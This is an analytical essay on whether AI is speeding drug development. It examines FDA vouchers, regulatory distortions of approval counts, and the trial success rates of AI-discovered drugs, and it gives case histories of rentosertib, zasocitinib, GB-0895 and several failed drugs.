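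Other critics doubt that the speed was worth it. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, told reporters that the programme combined political risk with little practical benefit (Kuntz 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*). Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the short timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). The agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the programme, although the health department insists that it is continuing. Nine drugs with vouchers still await a decision, and career staff are again setting their timelines.

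The voucher programme barely affected the year's count of novel drugs. Of the 46 on the FDA's list by 9 October 2026, three held vouchers: orforglipron, the cholesterol pill enlicitide and the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib. McGovern reports that daraxonrasib's approval took about as long as approvals of similar cancer drugs without vouchers, which leaves two that vouchers may have sped up. Most other voucher approvals were for products that the count excludes, such as a higher dose of Wegovy, a relaunched antibiotic and a gene therapy for deafness.

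### AI inside the regulators

Regulators review drugs developed with AI and also use AI themselves. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which can summarise side-effect reports and compare drug labels. Roland reports that the agency has drafted guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions, and that Japan's regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer and published a plan for using AI in its own work.

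Review times are a poor measure of AI's effect. The FDA works to deadlines negotiated with the industry, and it met them for 44 of its 46 novel approvals in 2025. Reviewers who finish their reading early may still decide close to the deadline, so AI could save them a lot of work without changing the median review time. The savings might instead show up as fewer missed deadlines or the same output from fewer staff. When the agency explained its 50-day review of orforglipron, it credited "cutting idle time" and constant contact with the company, and did not mention AI.

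The FDA had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If AI is helping the remaining reviewers, it may only be making up for the people who left.

### Changes to the trials themselves

Trials take far more time than review, so changes to trial rules could matter more, but there is little evidence of their effects. Australia offers the cleanest comparison with the United States. Teslo writes that most early trials in Australia can start once a hospital ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review the plan. In informal interviews, people in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast, but this estimate doesn't cover how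 long trials take.

China changed its rules on a larger scale. Since 2018, companies there have been able to begin a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. Chinese companies' share of the world's trial starts rose from 3% in 2013 to 14% in 2018 and 28% in 2023, according to the IQVIA Institute (2024). The share had already more than quadrupled by the year the rule took effect, so the rule can't explain most of the rise. Earlier reforms and a surge of investment probably explain more. In September 2025, China cut the wait to 30 working days for some innovative drugs. Trial starts by Chinese companies fell that year, but the new rule came too late in the year to have caused or prevented the drop. Britain's revised trial regulations took effect only in April 2026.

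In the United States, the most concrete change concerns biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines. Epstein and Niazi write for the Petrie-Flom Center that laboratory comparison with the original can make a separate trial of effectiveness unnecessary, and that the FDA increasingly agrees. Skipping that trial could save years for each biosimilar. But biosimilars aren't included in the count of novel drugs, and the same reasoning doesn't apply to a drug with an untested mechanism, which has no original to compare it with.

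American rules have also changed too often to study. Makary announced several policies in journal articles, and the FDA has since backed away from some of them, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. A rule that lasts a year affects only the short part of a drug's development that falls within that year.

### How rules distort the evidence about AI

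A rule change that speeds up review can look like faster science. If the FDA cut every review from twelve months to two on a single day, the drugs due for approval over the following ten months would all arrive early, adding about 39 approvals to the usual 46 or 47. That year's total of about 85 would be far outside normal variation, and people could easily credit AI. The next year the count would return to its old level, because the number of drugs entering review hadn't changed. If the agency later reversed the policy for every drug, approvals would drop to about eight for a year, and sceptics might conclude that AI had failed.

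The vouchers did this on a tiny scale. Orforglipron's original deadline was in January 2027, so its voucher probably moved its approval from the 2027 total to the 2026 total.

Slow rules can hide faster science in the same way. If AI doubled the number of good applications and the FDA could handle only as many as it does now, approvals would stay level while the backlog grew by a year's worth of applications every year. There is little sign of this so far, since the agency met nearly all its deadlines in 2025. But with 1,000 vacancies, it has less capacity to handle a surge, and Epstein and Niazi warn that AI-generated candidates may arrive faster than its system can handle them. A backlog would show up much sooner in the number of applications waiting for a decision than in the number of approvals.

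Comparing countries also helps separate the two effects. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reported on a study in which European authorisation followed FDA approval by a median of 5.2 months. The delay was 8.4 months in Japan, 9.6 in Canada and 11.9 in Australia. These delays would lengthen if only the FDA got faster, but should stay about the same if faster discovery led companies to file sooner everywhere.

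### Biology against institutions

People who think biology sets the limit can point to orforglipron. The FDA reviewed it about as fast as a regulator can, but showing how much weight patients lose and keep off still took 72 weeks of treatment. Epstein and Niazi give the harder case of a new Alzheimer's mechanism that nobody has tested in people. No computer model can yet establish that it changes the course of the disease, which progresses over years. Matching the fastest reviewing agency would also save an American company almost no time. In the study that RAPS reported, median review took 9.2 months in Japan, 9.6 in the United States and 14.1 in the European Union.

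But these agencies ask for much the same trials, so comparing their review times can't show whether the trials have to be so long. Teslo's examples are better evidence on that. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials, an early measurement that stands in for fractures, the outcome patients care about. The scientific evidence was mostly in place, and she attributes the delay to trial data scattered among companies, weak incentives for any one company to pay for a tool that all could use, and a slow and opaque approval process.

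She also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. Surrogates may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups differ in other ways, including how easily doctors can measure the disease with a blood test. It is also hard to divide the delay neatly between biology and regulation, because a surrogate saves time only if the biology provides an early signal that predicts the outcome and the regulator accepts it. Accepting a surrogate that predicts the outcome poorly would raise approvals without helping patients.

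Judging by the breakdown of the ten years, better organisation and more money could cut the time for an ordinary drug by up to half, and the remaining five years would depend mainly on the disease. AI might help with both halves, but the organisational savings don't require it, as the Covid vaccines showed. Osteoporosis, where the cost of fracture trials has driven companies away, could provide a cleaner test of a rule change than any so far. If regulators let companies measure bone density instead of counting fractures and the number of candidates then rose, the rule change would be the cause, even if AI had designed every new molecule.

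## Success rates of AI-discovered drugs as a group

A change in regulation affects every drug in development at the time, so comparing AI-discovered drugs with other drugs from the same years avoids much of the confusion that rule changes cause in industry-wide statistics. The comparison can also give an answer years before the first approvals. But the AI group is still small, and it may differ from other drugs in ways unrelated to AI.

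### The first comparison

Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group published the first comparison of this kind, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024). They looked at "AI-native" biotech companies, which have used AI as their basic technology from the start. They screened more than 100 such companies and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015, according to the review *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

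Their broad definition of an AI-discovered drug covered small molecules, antibodies and vaccines that came from AI, drugs aimed at a target that AI had found, and older drugs for which AI had found a new use. A drug could belong to several categories.

By December 2023, 24 of the AI-discovered drugs had completed Phase I and 21 (88%) had succeeded. Ten had completed Phase II and four (40%) had succeeded. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the study, gives past industry averages of roughly 40% to 65% for Phase I and 30% to 40% for Phase II. So the AI-discovered drugs did much better than average in Phase I and about as well as average in Phase II.

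AI-discovered drugs had no Phase III record yet, so the study assumed that they would succeed there as often as other drugs had. On that assumption, the chance that a drug entering Phase I wins approval rises from 5–10% to 9–18%, according to Santoro. The summary describes this as a doubling of R&D productivity.

That overstates the gain, almost all of which comes from Phase I. With Chancellor's industry rates for the other stages, raising Phase I success from 47.3% to 87.5% increases the chance of approval from 6.7% to 12.4%. But the extra drugs that pass Phase I need Phase II trials, which cost more. At the rates and trial costs in the earlier 100-candidate example, raising Phase I success to 87.5% increases approvals by 62% but cuts the trial cost per approval by only about 10%.

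### The 2026 updates

The IQVIA Institute's 2026 comparison used a stricter definition, including only programmes whose use of AI the institute had verified. It also used a better comparison group, programmes without AI at small companies of the same type and size. Roland reports that 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I in the most recent three years, a substantially higher share than in the comparison group. The two groups did equally well in Phase II, and too few AI programmes had finished Phase III to analyse.

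Success rates across the industry held steady in 2025, but Applied Clinical Trials reports that clinical productivity improved, mainly because late-stage trials went better. AI-discovered drugs can hardly have caused the improvement, since so few had reached late-stage trials.

Roland describes the AI group as relatively small but doesn't give the number of programmes in it or the success rate of its peers. If it had 40 programmes and 30 passed, the 95% confidence interval would run from 59% to 87%. The fall from 88% in the 2024 study to 75% could be due to chance rather than to AI-discovered drugs getting worse. If the true rate had been 75% all along, the 2024 study's group of 24 would still have had 21 or more successes about one time in nine.

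For the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, Haque, Sai-Palm and their colleagues counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs at 63 companies (*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, as reported in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, 2026). By 1 December 2025, 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. These counts are not success rates, since many of the other drugs were still in trials.

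| Source | Drugs in the AI group | Phase I | Phase II | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | 75 from AI-native companies, to December 2023 | 21 of 24 succeeded (88%) | 4 of 10 succeeded (40%) | Past industry averages |
| Roland, for IQVIA | Verified AI programmes at small companies, latest three years | 75% succeeded | Level with peers | Programmes without AI at similar companies |
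| Haque and Sai-Palm | 117 at 63 companies, to December 2025 | 60 completed | 8 completed | None |

The best-known sceptical response is a 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, led by the drug discovery scientist Andreas Bender. It calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited", and Primack and Rychlewski report its finding that AI-derived drugs get stuck in Phase II much as other drugs do. Shaywitz, one of the co-authors, says the article asks why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in the productivity statistics. (The economist Robert Solow once said much the same about computers.)

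Scientists at AI companies accept that AI-discovered drugs have failed in Phase II about as often as others. Insilico Medicine's scientists wrote this in their 2025 paper on the company's lung disease drug, rentosertib. Bender and his co-authors reject the excuse that drug development takes a long time, because many AI enthusiasts had promised to shorten it. That is a fair criticism of the enthusiasts, but it isn't evidence of how the drugs now in trials will do.

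### How much ten drugs can show

Four successes out of ten is a rate of 40%, but with so few drugs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 12% to 74%. Ten drugs would produce four or more successes only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 12%, and four or fewer only about 2.5% of the time if it were 74%.

The result is therefore consistent both with AI making no difference and with AI doubling the success rate. If the true rate were Chancellor's 28%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time. If it were 56%, they would produce four or fewer about 24% of the time. The projection to approval is just as uncertain. With Chancellor's rates for Phase III and review, an AI-discovered drug entering Phase I would have a 5% chance of approval at the low end of the interval and a 33% chance at the high end.

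Whether the ten drugs appear to do better than usual in Phase II depends on the industry average used for comparison. Jayatunga and colleagues compared the drugs' 40% success rate with an industry range of 30–40% and found no clear difference. The investment data firm PitchBook compared the same 40% with an industry average of 29% and counted it as a gain, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook projected that overall success could rise from about 8% to 18%, though it noted that the figure was based on few trials.

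How many drugs would settle it? Suppose p₀ is the old success rate and p₁ the new one. The usual formula for the number of drugs, n, is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a rise from 30% to 40%, n is 172. This assumes the industry's 30% is exactly right. If researchers also have to estimate the old rate from a comparison group, they need about 356 drugs in each group.

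| Phase II success rises from 30% to | AI drugs needed if the 30% is exact | Drugs needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 675 | 1,375 |
| 40% | 172 | 356 |
| 50% | 44 | 93 |
| 60% | 20 | 42 |

Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 AI-discovered drugs that had entered human trials. Even if all of them had finished Phase II, the group would have been too small to detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40%. Researchers could probably detect a larger rise, from 30% to 50%, by 2029 if 45 of the 60 drugs that had completed Phase I by December 2025 finish Phase II by then.

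### Why the Phase I rate might be high

The 2024 Phase I result is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the true success rate were 65%, the top of the industry range, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about one time in 75. But the AI-discovered drugs differ from other drugs in several ways besides the use of AI, and some of those differences could raise their Phase I success rate.

One is its choice of targets. Jayatunga and colleagues suggested that AI companies may favour well-validated ones. If other companies have already tested drugs against a protein in patients, a new drug against it is less likely to cause unexpected side effects in Phase I. IQVIA's data support the suggestion, since the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target.

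However, other companies also concentrate on familiar targets. Shaywitz, citing Daphne Koller of insitro, notes that the number of new targets entering the industry's pipeline each year fell sharply over a decade while the pipeline nearly doubled. Drugs are also more likely to work when there is good evidence that their target drives the disease. So if well-validated targets were the whole explanation, AI-discovered drugs should do better in Phase II as well. There is no sign that they do, although with only ten drugs, an improvement could easily go undetected.

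Repurposed drugs may also inflate the success rate, because many already have a safety record and should rarely fail for safety reasons. They dominated the AI group before 2020 and still made up about 15% of it in 2023. But they probably don't explain the whole result. If six of the 21 successes were repurposed drugs, the success rate without them would be 15 out of 18, or 83%.

The mix of diseases probably lowers the success rate of AI-discovered drugs, because about half of them were for cancer, where drugs fail more often. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, give failure rates for cancer drugs between 2017 and 2025 that imply success rates of 35% in Phase I, 21% in Phase II and 56% in Phase III. An average across all diseases is therefore too demanding a comparison for this group. However, cancer trials take longer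 than most, so the drugs that had finished by December 2023 may include a smaller share of cancer drugs than the whole group.

### When companies stop a drug

A drug counts as succeeding in Phase I if it goes on to Phase II, which depends on its owner as well as on the molecule. A large company with dozens of candidates may drop a safe drug that looks weak or unprofitable, while a small company with one drug and investors waiting for news has strong reasons to continue. Such choices can greatly affect success rates. In Chancellor's figures, the industry-wide Phase I rate was above 75% in 2006–08, without modern AI, before companies began using Phase I to weed out weak drugs.

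IQVIA's comparison matches companies on size, which removes part of this problem but not all of it, because AI companies may have more money than their peers. Venture capitalists have invested more than $40 billion in AI drug companies this decade, according to Primack and Rychlewski, and a well-funded company can keep developing a doubtful drug.

Roland uses the Phase II results to check whether AI companies are only pushing weak drugs through Phase I. If they were, those drugs should fail in Phase II and lower the group's success rate there. Suppose AI raised the Phase I rate from Chancellor's 47.3% to 75%, but none of the extra drugs worked. The Phase II rate would then fall from 28% to about 18%. It didn't fall in IQVIA's data, and in the 2024 study it was 40%, or four of ten drugs. If the true rate were 18%, four or more of ten drugs would succeed only about 8% of the time. So the extra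 drugs probably include some that work, but reliably detecting a drop from 28% to 18% would take about 136 drugs.

Companies also abandon safe drugs. According to the summary of the 2024 study, many of the Phase I failures and several of those in Phase II came from business decisions rather than technical problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* gives the example of DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug that its developers dropped after Phase I despite a good safety profile. Leaving out such cases can change the success rate a lot. If two of the six Phase II failures were business decisions, the rate without them would be four out of eight, or 50%. But a fair comparison would also have to leave out business decisions among other drugs, and industry averages usually count every drug that stops.

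These success rates are reliable only if failures become public. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the outcomes in the 2024 study came from company announcements instead of independent registries. Companies announce successes promptly but may just remove a failed project from their website. Five unreported failures would have lowered the Phase I rate from 88% to 72%, and about 20 would have lowered it to Chancellor's 47.3%. Twenty isn't impossible, since 51 of the 75 drugs had no Phase I result in the count, but it would mean that nearly half of all completed Phase I trials went unnoticed, even among companies the study tracked.

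### Who counts as AI-discovered

The label "AI-discovered" covers drugs that received very different amounts of help from AI. In some projects AI chose both the target and the molecule, while in others it only helped chemists screen or improve compounds. Regulators don't record the difference, so each count depends on the rules used by whoever compiled it.

The published counts are hard to reconcile. The 2024 study found 75 drugs that had entered trials by the end of 2023. IntuitionLabs cites a count by Medspark, a trade tracker, of more than 173 in early 2026, up from roughly two dozen in late 2023. Two dozen is far below 75 but matches the number that had completed Phase I, so the apparent sevenfold growth may come from comparing drugs that had completed Phase I with drugs that had entered trials. Haque and Sai-Palm counted eight drugs that had completed Phase II by December 2025, fewer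 than the ten in the 2024 study, whose data ended two years earlier.

Loose labels can bias the group's success rate in either direction. If a count includes many drugs to which AI contributed almost nothing, the rate will move towards the industry average and hide a real benefit. If companies call a drug AI-discovered only after it does well, the rate will be too high. Whether the psoriasis drug zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed, and the answer matters because it may become the group's first approval. Researchers could avoid the upward bias by classifying each drug when it enters Phase I, before anyone knows the result. IQVIA verified that AI was involved, which is much better than relying on what companies say, but Roland doesn't explain when IQVIA classified the drugs.

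### Better chemistry without better biology

If the gain in Phase I is real and Phase II success hasn't changed, the most natural explanation is that AI has improved molecules but not scientists' knowledge of disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including whether people tolerate it and whether it stays in the body long enough. Phase II mainly tests whether acting on the target helps patients.

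PitchBook suggests another explanation for the higher Phase I success, which is better choice of targets. This could be true in a narrow sense, because some proteins are safer to block than others. But if AI were also better at finding proteins that cause disease, the improvement should be larger in Phase II, where choosing the wrong protein matters most.

Better chemistry should still help a little in Phase II, because some drugs fail there when too little of the drug reaches the right tissue. Koller accepts this, according to Shaywitz. Suppose that 35% of drugs entering Phase II aim at the right target, and that 80% of those work well enough to show a benefit. Phase II success is then 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%. Perfect molecules would raise it only to 35%, and confirming that rise would take about 335 drugs. Doubling the share of right targets instead would raise it to 56%, which about 22 drugs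 could confirm. Even perfect chemistry could therefore go undetected in the data so far, but the data make a very large improvement in the choice of targets less likely.

Chemistry, like mathematics, probably improved first because its results are quick to check. A laboratory can measure within days whether a molecule binds to a protein, but a trial may take years to show whether a drug slows dementia. Useful data on disease are also scarcer. Koller points out that datasets of hundreds of millions of cells can cover very little of the relevant biology, because they record only a few kinds of intervention in a few types of cell.

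However, the Phase II results are not strong evidence that AI is bad at choosing targets, because most of the effort went into other uses of AI. Target discovery accounted for a smaller share of IQVIA's programmes than molecule design did. IntuitionLabs describes a BenevolentAI eczema drug, aimed at a target the company's AI had proposed, that was safe but didn't relieve itching or inflammation. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, adds an ALS drug from Verge Genomics that got no further than an early trial. But most drugs fail, so two failures prove little. A fairer test would separate drugs whose targets AI chose from drugs whose molecules it designed for known targets, but the 2024 study had only ten Phase II results across five categories of AI use, or about two per category.

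The results are also too old to show how well current AI works. Drugs that finished Phase II by the end of 2023 usually came from tools that were several years old by then, and the models companies use in 2026 are far stronger. Those models might be better at choosing targets, but the first drugs to depend on them won't finish Phase II until the early 2030s.

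## Individual AI-discovered drugs from design to approval

The histories of individual drugs record how long each drug spent at each stage and why it waited, which group success rates don't. They can show how fast a project can go and where it is delayed, but a few famous drugs can't show how much AI helps on average.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has the strongest claim to the label "AI-discovered" because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients two to four years after diagnosis. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), a program called PandaOmics combined data from scarred tissue with biological networks, papers and patents, and ranked a protein called TNIK first. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested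 the promising ones.

Scientists had long investigated the protein TNIK, as the drug's developers acknowledge in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, but its connection with this disease was new. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to a lead investigator on the trial, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

Insilico says its projects take 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate for animal safety testing, after chemists have made only 60 to 200 molecules. It gives the usual time as 2.5 to 4 years, which implies a saving of one to three years. Santoro reported a longer usual time of four to six years, which would make the saving as large as five years. Insilico announced rentosertib as a candidate in February 2021, so work on it probably began in about 2019. The first volunteer took a dose in November 2021.

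After that the project moved at an ordinary speed. Insilico began enrolling patients for a Phase IIa trial in April 2023, its scientists wrote in *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* (Springer Nature Communities). Each of the 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, but Insilico didn't announce the first results until November 2024, 19 months after enrolment began. The trial took this long even though Insilico had chosen China for its "extremely efficient" enrolment, as its chief executive told the biotech magazine GEN in *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*.

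The next delay was the longest. It took another 22 months for the first Phase III patient to receive a dose, on 9 September 2026, while all the gaps between an average drug's trials total about 20 months. Insilico's delay was this long even though it skipped Phase IIb, a larger trial that companies often use to settle the dose, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Money may have been part of the reason, since the company went public in Hong Kong during the wait, in December 2025.

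The Phase IIa trial measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by 98.4 mL in patients on the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. That is a large difference for a disease in which lung capacity normally only declines, but each group had only about 18 people. IntuitionLabs' *AI discovered drugs clinical trials 2026* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the rise on the top dose. If patients on placebo varied as much, the 118.7 mL difference between the groups has a standard error of about 63 mL. That makes the difference 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. Insilico designed the trial mainly to test safety, and the drug met its safety goal. AJMC (2024) reported mild to moderate side effects such as diarrhoea and abnormal liver function.

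Phase III should settle whether the drug works. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and follow them for a year. If half take rentosertib, each group will be about nine times as large as in Phase IIa. The standard error will then be about a third as large, as long as patients' results vary no more over a year than over 12 weeks. In that case, even an effect half as large as the early one would be nearly three standard errors from zero.

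The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III, so 2030 is plausible if the drug works. Approval in 2030 would come about 11 years after the project began, compared with the usual 14, and eight or nine years after the first human dose, compared with the usual ten. Most of the time saved would come from discovery and from skipping a trial.

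The 2030 approval would come from China's regulator. Insilico plans a separate Phase IIb/III trial in the United States, so the first drug with an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule could reach patients years before it adds to the FDA's count of novel drugs.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is a pill for plaque psoriasis that blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals. It came from Nimbus Therapeutics, which the investment firm Atlas Venture and the software company Schrödinger founded in 2009 to design drugs mainly by computer. The founders planned to get five development candidates in two years for $10 million. Jeb Keiper (2023), Nimbus's chief executive at the time, writes that they got one in five years for $50 million.

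Nimbus and Schrödinger chose the protein TYK2 as a drug target in 2011 because genetic evidence tied it to immune diseases, according to *Selective TYK2 Inhibition* in Schrödinger's magazine, Extrapolations. They first designed a drug for the protein's active site, where its chemical reactions happen. Three related proteins have nearly identical active sites, so drugs that bind there tend to block them too and cause side effects. The team had just found a candidate when the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a molecule could switch off TYK2 by binding elsewhere on the protein, without blocking its relatives. The team dropped its candidate and started again.

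Computers saved time on the second attempt. The scientists found very potent starting structures in about three months, then calculated how tightly more than 13,000 compounds would bind. Schrödinger says laboratory tests of those compounds would have taken more than five years. But chemists without the software would never have made that many, so it probably saved less time than that.

Most of the delays that followed came from business and legal matters rather than chemistry. In 2017 Nimbus sold the biotech company Celgene an option to buy the programme once early human data were available. In January 2019 BMS, which had just started Phase III trials of its own TYK2 pill, announced that it was buying Celgene. It kept the option as a backup in case its own pill failed. Nimbus "slowly started" Phase I in 2020, Keiper writes, and then spent 2021 in a legal fight that left it the sole owner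 in January 2022. How much time the dispute added is unknown, but better design software would not have prevented it.

Development sped up once the ownership was clear. A Phase IIb trial in 260 patients succeeded in late 2022, and within weeks the Japanese company Takeda agreed to buy the drug for $4 billion up front. Takeda announced successful Phase III results in December 2025. According to AIAIAI.FYI, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. The drug then beat BMS's pill, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison, with 36.5% of patients having completely clear skin at week 16, against 13.9% on Sotyktu (Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*).

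The FDA began its priority review in September 2026. The agency normally takes 60 days to accept an application, so Takeda probably filed in July, about seven months after it had the results. Preparing an application is mostly desk work, which AI might shorten. European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

A decision in March 2027 would come about seven years after Phase I began, three years sooner than the industry median. The molecule may not be the only reason, because psoriasis is quick to study. Many people have it, doctors can see whether a drug works, and 16 weeks is long enough to judge.

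The direct comparison with Sotyktu also shows why a better molecule doesn't shrink trials as much as statistics alone would allow. By the formula from the discussion of group success rates, a trial with about 57 patients per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Takeda found. But Takeda tested zasocitinib in nearly 3,000 patients across its Phase III trials. People may take a psoriasis pill for years, so regulators want evidence about uncommon side effects, which a small trial can't provide however well the drug works.

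Whether zasocitinib was developed quickly depends on the starting date. It took about 16 years from the choice of target in 2011 to the FDA's decision, longer than the average drug takes. IntuitionLabs dates the start of the work to around 2016, which makes it 11 years. It is seven years from 2020, when Nimbus says it identified the compound. Computer design gave Nimbus a better pill than BMS's Sotyktu, but Sotyktu was approved in September 2022, four and a half years before zasocitinib's decision date.

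### Does zasocitinib count as an AI drug?

Many news outlets call zasocitinib AI-designed. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he wouldn't call a molecule that dates from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". His reluctance deserves some weight because Nimbus sells its skill in drug design and has more to gain from accepting the label than from rejecting it.

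Part of the dispute is about method. The main tool was free energy perturbation, which estimates how much more tightly one molecule binds than a slightly different one. A computer simulates the atoms as one molecule gradually turns into the other and calculates the change in energy from physics, not from patterns learned from data. Schrödinger's staff describe their work on TYK2 entirely as this kind of physics-based simulation. But according to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus combined the simulations with machine learning, and Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI lets researchers "massively increase" the number of compounds they design and screen.

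People also disagree about how established the target was when Nimbus chose it. IntuitionLabs quotes a commentary that describes Nimbus as a later entrant that built a better molecule against a known, clinically validated target. That is a little unfair, since Nimbus chose TYK2 eleven years before the FDA approved Sotyktu. But the team relied on existing genetic evidence, and the idea of binding outside the active site came from BMS. Computers helped only with the molecule. Zasocitinib is therefore AI-discovered only if physics simulation counts as AI, or if machine learning contributed more than Schrödinger's account suggests.

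Physics simulations improve with faster computers and better models of how atoms interact, so their success is weak evidence for forecasting what language models, or other systems that learn from data, will do for chemistry.

### GB-0895

GB-0895 has a clearer link to machine learning. Generate Biomedicines says this antibody was "optimized using AI" to bind very tightly to TSLP, a protein that helps cause airway inflammation, and to stay in the body for a long time. Patients with severe asthma would need one injection every six months. The target is again a known one, since the FDA approved another company's TSLP antibody in 2021.

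Generate has two Phase III trials, each meant to enroll 786 people. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028. Recruitment would then take two years or more, compared with an industry median of 16.3 months. The main results should come in late 2028 or early 2029. The drug's main attraction is that it is long-lasting, but this does not speed up its trials, because two injections take a year and researchers have to wait to see whether patients have fewer asthma attacks.

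MedCity News' *The AI Drug Discovery Race Is Heating Up*, an opinion piece by the consultant Andrew Ryscavage, ranks antibodies among the most promising uses of AI. Antibodies are proteins, and a protein's sequence of building blocks largely determines what it binds, so a model trained on millions of sequences learns from data directly relevant to designing them. Ryscavage thinks models trained on cell images, papers or patient records learn what a disease looks like but not what causes it. If he is right, GB-0895 should bind TSLP as well as Generate says, and its success with patients will depend mostly on what was already known about TSLP.

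### Drugs that failed

Exscientia, a British AI company, designed DSP-1181 with the Japanese company Sumitomo in about 12 months, compared with the usual time of roughly five years. The drug entered human trials in January 2020, and the companies' early announcement gave the impression that AI was transforming drug development. They stopped work on the drug in 2021 because it didn't meet their criteria, so the faster design didn't lead to a medicine.

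REC-994 is an existing compound that Recursion, which merged with Exscientia in 2024, identified rather than designed. The company altered cells, photographed them, and used AI to look for a compound that might treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. Recursion announced in September 2024 that REC-994 had met its safety goal in Phase II. By May 2025 longer follow-up had shown no lasting improvement, and the company stopped the project.

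Recursion was also short of money. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion shelved three drugs that month to cut costs after the merger. A richer company might have paid for another trial, although the data gave little reason to run one. The failure fits Ryscavage's argument about cell images, since a compound can make cells look healthier without helping the patient. But most drugs fail in Phase II, so one failure is weak evidence for any explanation.

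In August 2025, Schrödinger stopped the Phase I trial of its own leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, after two patients died and it judged that the drug had contributed. The company's simulations also produced zasocitinib, which did well in thousands of people. The simulations predict how tightly a molecule binds a protein, but not what blocking that protein will do to a very ill patient. It is unclear from the deaths whether the molecule or its target was at fault.

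Santoro argues in ProMarket that drugs fail because either the molecule or the biological idea is wrong, and that AI has "largely conquered" the first problem but made little progress on the second. REC-994 fits the claim about biological ideas. The claim about molecules looks too strong, because the developers of DSP-1181 and SGR-2921 dropped those drugs in or after Phase I, before they could test whether either one worked.

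### What a first approval would mean

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, the approval will confirm that a molecule designed largely by computer can pass every stage of testing. The direct comparison with Sotyktu, which blocks the same protein, is more impressive than the approval. Completely clear skin was 2.6 times as common among patients on zasocitinib, so its better chemistry made a difference to them.

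Some AI-discovered drug was almost certain to win approval eventually, so the first approval would not show that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed. Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had reached human trials. If each had only the industry's average 6.7% chance of approval, about eight would be approved, and the chance of no approvals would be about one in 3,000. If AI doubled each drug's chance, about 16 would be approved. At least one approval is almost equally likely in both cases, so we could distinguish them only by counting later approvals.

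Approval also would not show that AI can choose targets, or that current AI speeds up research. Nimbus chose the target from genetic studies in 2011 and had the molecule by 2020, before today's strongest models existed. Rejection would be equally hard to interpret, because the FDA sometimes turns down a drug over problems at a factory, which would not change the trial results.

The date of the first approval also depends on what counts as an AI-discovered drug. If zasocitinib qualifies, the first approval could come in March 2027. If it doesn't, the next candidate with a date for its Phase III results is GB-0895, which is very unlikely to win approval before late 2029. Classifying zasocitinib differently could therefore move this milestone by two and a half years or more, without changing when any drug reaches patients.

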